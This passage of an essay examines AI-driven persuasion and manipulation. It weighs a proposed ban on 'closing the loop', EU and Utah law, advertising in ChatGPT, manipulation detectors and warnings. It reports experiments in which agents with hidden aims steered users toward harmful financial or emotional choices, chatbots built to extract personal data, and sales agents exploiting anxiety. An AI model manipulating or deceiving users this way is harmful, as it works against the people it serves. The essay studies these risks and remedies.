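In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues studied influence that harms the user. They had 233 participants discuss financial or emotional decisions with one of three agents. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a harmful option, and one had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents moved people towards the harmful options, and the tactics made little difference. The hidden aim was enough to influence people without the training in sales tactics and psychology that Rosenberg expects.

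Rosenberg's abstract also warns of agents that fool people into revealing personal data. According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), chatbots built for that purpose got users to disclose 12.5 times more than they otherwise would have in the most extreme result.

In the debate experiment, about three quarters of those who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. But people tend to miss whose interests an AI serves. Software designed to detect manipulative language may not help much, since Shen and colleagues found that the scores from four such detection methods didn't correspond to how much people's beliefs had changed.

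### From the experiment to the world

Participants in these studies were paid to talk to a chatbot and give it their attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He expects this and other bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He accepts that AI makes persuasion cheaper, citing an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

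Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects of AI persuasion should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use models that out-persuaded experts in a study. He finds no evidence of such effects.

Both arguments are stronger against political propaganda than against the sales agents in Rosenberg's paper. A voter can ignore a campaign message, but someone who asks a chatbot which car to buy has already given it her attention. The absence of visible effects is also weaker evidence about covert selling. If fewer than one in ten buyers can tell that an agent is steering them, most won't report it, and the evidence would have to come from the companies' sales records.

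## The proposed ban on closing the loop

Rosenberg's paper ends with a two-sentence recommendation. He writes that regulators should, at a minimum, consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users to persuade them. Closing the loop means using a person's reactions during a conversation to choose the next attempt to persuade her. As an example, he suggests barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions through the voice, the face or other biometrics (measurements of the body), which is much narrower than the ban because people also react in words.

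Rosenberg's later proposals are broader. In his article for CEPA, he proposes stopping AI systems from using "verbal and emotional reactions" to target people. In the XR Guild text, he also suggests banning records of how each person responds to different conversational styles and persuasive tactics, a ban that would break the slower loop.

*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* has the longest list of proposed rules. Rosenberg wants virtual spokespeople to look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. He would limit the use of emotional data and require platforms to tell users when they collect it. He would also ban agents from copying a user's own face, voice, gestures or speech patterns, because people tend to trust a generated face more when it includes some of their own features. Elsewhere in the chapter,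 though, he asks only for strict regulation of agents that mirror gestures and speech rhythm, since mirroring could help a tutor build rapport with a pupil.

Rosenberg concedes that using AI agents to "optimally upsell customers is not a societal threat" and says his larger concern is propaganda. This fits poorly with a ban that would apply to every salesbot.

### Three test cases

Rosenberg's proposals would affect three kinds of agent very differently. The first is a version of Nora's car agent that has no camera or microphone and works only through text. The second is a coach that a smoker has signed up with to help her quit. The third is a voice assistant sponsored by a coffee-machine maker to recommend its product.

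| | Text-only sales chatbot | Stop-smoking coach | Paid voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biometric tracking | No effect | Can't listen for stress in her voice | No effect if it ignores tone of voice |
| Ban on all persuasive loops | Can't adapt its pitch | Can't adapt its encouragement | No effect if it recommends once and doesn't press |
| Ban on persuasion records | Can't learn what works on Nora | Has to forget what helped last week | Little effect |
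| Sponsor disclosure | Little effect on a carmaker's own site | Matters only if a third party pays | Has to name the coffee-machine maker |

The biometric ban would not break the sales chatbot's feedback loop, because the chatbot can still gauge Nora's reactions from her words. The ban would remove sensors whose persuasive value is still a forecast, but every AI persuader in the experiments relied on people's words.

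The broad ban does cover the chatbot, but it seems to rule out almost any sales conversation. If Nora says the car is too expensive, the chatbot couldn't even suggest a cheaper model, because it would be using her reaction to choose its next attempt to sell her something. It would have to recite a fixed pitch or stop selling. A legislature might reasonably want that outcome, but banning conversational selling by machines is a bigger step than banning one technique.

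An AI coach that helps someone stop smoking is meant to persuade her. When she says that she always wants a cigarette after dinner, the coach suggests a walk. The ban's wording covers this too, since the coach uses her reactions for a persuasive purpose. Rosenberg's later exemption for influence that users explicitly request would allow it. But suppose a maker of nicotine gum pays for the coach, and the coach steers her towards its brand. She agreed to be persuaded to stop smoking, but not to buy that gum. The exemption should therefore depend on whether she chose the objective, and not only on whether she agreed to use a persuasive agent.

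Neither version of the ban covers the voice assistant. Suppose someone asks for a good coffee machine, the assistant warmly describes the sponsor's model, and he orders it. This doesn't close the loop, because the assistant didn't need his reaction. Of Rosenberg's proposals, only sponsor disclosure addresses this case. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the steering.

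### What an inspector could check

The proposed ban depends on the words "for persuasive purposes", but a transcript seldom shows what the purpose was. An inspector who read Nora's conversation would find a customer worried about money and an agent that offered monthly instalments, as a helpful employee might have done.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran into this problem when they tried to detect manipulative tactics and hidden incentives from text alone. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was only between 0.01 and 0.11.

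Conspicuous cases are easier to judge. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether chatbot replies contained manipulative patterns such as flattery or an obvious bias towards one brand, and their agreement was 0.78. But the researchers had scripted those patterns into the conversations, and a company that expected an inspection would take more care to hide such patterns.

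An inspector would learn more from examining the system than from reading its transcripts. The agent's instructions and the measure of success used to train it may show whether the company rewarded it for making sales or for satisfying customers. The inspector could also run paired tests with simulated customers. If the agent recommends a different car when only the sponsor changes, the sponsor is affecting the advice. If two customers have the same needs and budget but one sounds more anxious, and only the anxious one hears that the offer ends tonight, the agent is responding to her anxiety. These tests require access to the company's systems, which Rosenberg's proposal doesn't mention.

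The biometric ban is easier to enforce, though harder than it looks. Rosenberg notes that some models now process audio and video directly. Such a model may have no separate emotion detector to switch off, because it receives the tone of voice along with the words. A regulator could require sales agents to convert speech to text first and discard the recording. That rule would be clear, but it would make the agents worse at understanding people who are upset or joking.

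### European and American law

Rosenberg complained in 2023 that the European Union's draft AI Act addressed these risks only "peripherally", for instance by limiting real-time biometric sensing. In his article for CEPA, he objected that the draft did not directly mention conversational AI. This was a little harsh, because the draft already restricted manipulative techniques and required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. But he was right that it had no specific rule on feedback during a conversation, and the Act the EU adopted in 2024 has none either.

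Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The company doesn't have to intend the distortion. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

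The harm threshold is the main difference from Rosenberg's proposal. If the agent talks Nora into a sound but slightly expensive car, it probably hasn't broken Article 5, however closely it tracked her reactions, but it may have if it deceives her into a loan that ruins her. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and persuasion is lawful when it is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The stop-smoking coach is therefore allowed. The undisclosed coffee-machine recommendation would probably fall below the harm threshold, although EU consumer law separately restricts hidden advertising.

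The Act is narrower on emotion recognition than Rosenberg's biometric example. It bans software that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes such software as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but tracking its customers' emotions doesn't breach this ban. The guidelines also treat inferring emotion from the content of written text as outside the rule, because the text isn't biometric data, so the Act has the same gap for text as Rosenberg's example. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone the high-risk obligations but would not change the wording of the manipulation ban.

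Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, House Bill 452, does cover text. It prohibits suppliers from using what a user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to advertise the chatbot itself. A chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must clearly label the advertisement and disclose any sponsor. The law also restricts the sale and sharing of users' messages, and violations carry fines of up to $2,500 each.

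The law stops a chatbot from using what the user says to shape a sales pitch, without requiring anyone to prove harm or read intent from a transcript. It also handles the sponsored coach well. If the coach counts as a mental-health chatbot, it may use everything the smoker tells it to help her quit, but not to sell her gum. The drawback is that the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe do, so it doesn't apply to Nora's car agent.

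### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries. The company's two kinds of advertising correspond to Rosenberg's four steps in different ways.

| | Ordinary advertisement | Sponsored Agent |
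|---|---|---|
| Influence | A labelled advertisement, usually below an answer | A labelled chat that opens after the user clicks an advertisement |
| Sense | The current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats, memory and reactions to advertisements | The user's questions and stated priorities |
| Adjust | Which advertisement appears, and its wording | The agent's next reply |
| Repeat | With later advertisements | With every turn of the chat |
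| For whom | Advertisers, who bid for the space | The business that sponsors the agent |

For ordinary advertisements, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the signals the system uses and explains that it ranks them by a combination of factors, including relevance and advertisers' bids. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that fits an advertisement's wording to the conversation, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

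This system senses and adjusts, but it is some way from a virtual spokesperson. OpenAI states that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' chats. If so, the loop changes which advertisements users see but not the main conversation. It could still become quite effective. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it will use advertisements' performance and users' feedback to improve relevance. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes tools that let advertisers send data on purchases and other results back to the advertising system. This data could show what changed a customer's behaviour as well as what she clicked on.

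OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and doesn't currently accept political advertising. It doesn't show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Users can turn personalisation off, but the current chat will still affect which advertisements they see. The limits on politics address Rosenberg's fears about democracy better than his fears about predatory selling, and OpenAI could change them at any time.

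Sponsored Agents are much closer to what Rosenberg predicted. OpenAI announced a US test of them on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Schwartz (2026) explains in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the user can tell the agent what matters to her, ask follow-up questions and then go to the business's website. The chat is separate from her original conversation. This satisfies Rosenberg's demand for disclosure, and a user who clicks on an advertisement knows roughly what kind of chat she is starting.

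It is less clear what the agent may do with her answers. OpenAI tells users that an advertiser they message through an ad will see only the messages they send it directly. But its help page on advertising does not limit how an agent may adapt its pitch to those messages or what the business may keep about how she responded, which are the two loops that worry Rosenberg.

Rosenberg's biometric ban would not affect OpenAI's advertising, because none of the signals OpenAI lists is an emotional reaction read from the face or voice. The broad ban would probably prohibit Sponsored Agents whose replies are designed to make a sale. If a legislature extended Utah's rule to all chatbots, it would go further and stop OpenAI from using a conversation to choose the advertisement below it.

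### Warnings during the conversation

A regulator could make sure users notice the loop instead of banning it. Smith and colleagues tested this with 488 Americans who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the agent's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could click to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

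Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale without warnings, and 3.3 points with them. This is a large effect, but the experiment's design favored the warnings in two ways. The labels came from the plan the agent wrote before each reply, which a predatory company would be unlikely to publish. The researchers had also instructed the agent to back off when a participant resisted, whereas Rosenberg's agent would treat a user's new suspicion as another objection to overcome. Since every participant talked to a manipulative agent, the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would turn people against honest advice.

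AI Watchdog uses a separate model to read the conversation, so it doesn't need the chatbot's cooperation. A cartoon dog barks when the model detects a manipulative pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered them at ten scripted points. People without the dog followed the steering 71.7% of the time, while those who got warnings they could dismiss followed it 53.7% of the time. When the chatbot praised a more expensive hotel with worse ratings, half of the people without the dog chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warnings.

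Neither making people reply to each warning in writing nor briefing them beforehand helped significantly. The dismissable warnings worked without making people more likely to flag manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The dog raised about four false alarms per person over the 18 turns the researchers had scripted as neutral. People might well learn to ignore it after a few weeks.

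Warnings would not interfere with the stop-smoking coach, at least if the detector could recognise that the user had asked for persuasion. But users would still have to resist manipulation themselves, and even in the group that received warnings in the first trial, about 40% of messages showed no resistance. Smith and colleagues argue that the system itself should stop manipulating when a user objects.

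### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes a more radical remedy in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025). He calls for "datarails", legal limits on a model's training data. Lawmakers would prohibit developers from training models on neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, anchoring and how framing a choice affects decisions. He argues that it is nearly impossible to make guardrails on a model's output work, because they have to catch every harmful reply. A model that never learned about people's weaknesses would be less able to exploit them.

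The proposal responds to Rosenberg's prediction that companies will train agents in sales tactics and psychology, and it would not require anyone to judge the purpose of each conversation. But a model can learn to persuade without being trained on research about persuasion. Novels, advertisements and online arguments contain many examples of people flattering, frightening and hurrying one another, usually without technical terms such as "loss aversion". A company that rewarded its agent for sales would also teach it which approaches work, even if its training never explained why.

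The experiments give another reason for doubt. Psychological tactics added little in the study by Sabour and colleagues, and persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. No developer could remove facts from the training data and still have a useful product.

Datarails would also make good agents worse. The stop-smoking coach needs to know why people give in to cravings they will regret in an hour, which is the kind of present bias Skladany wants to exclude. A tool like AI Watchdog may need similar knowledge to recognise manipulative replies and explain them to the user.
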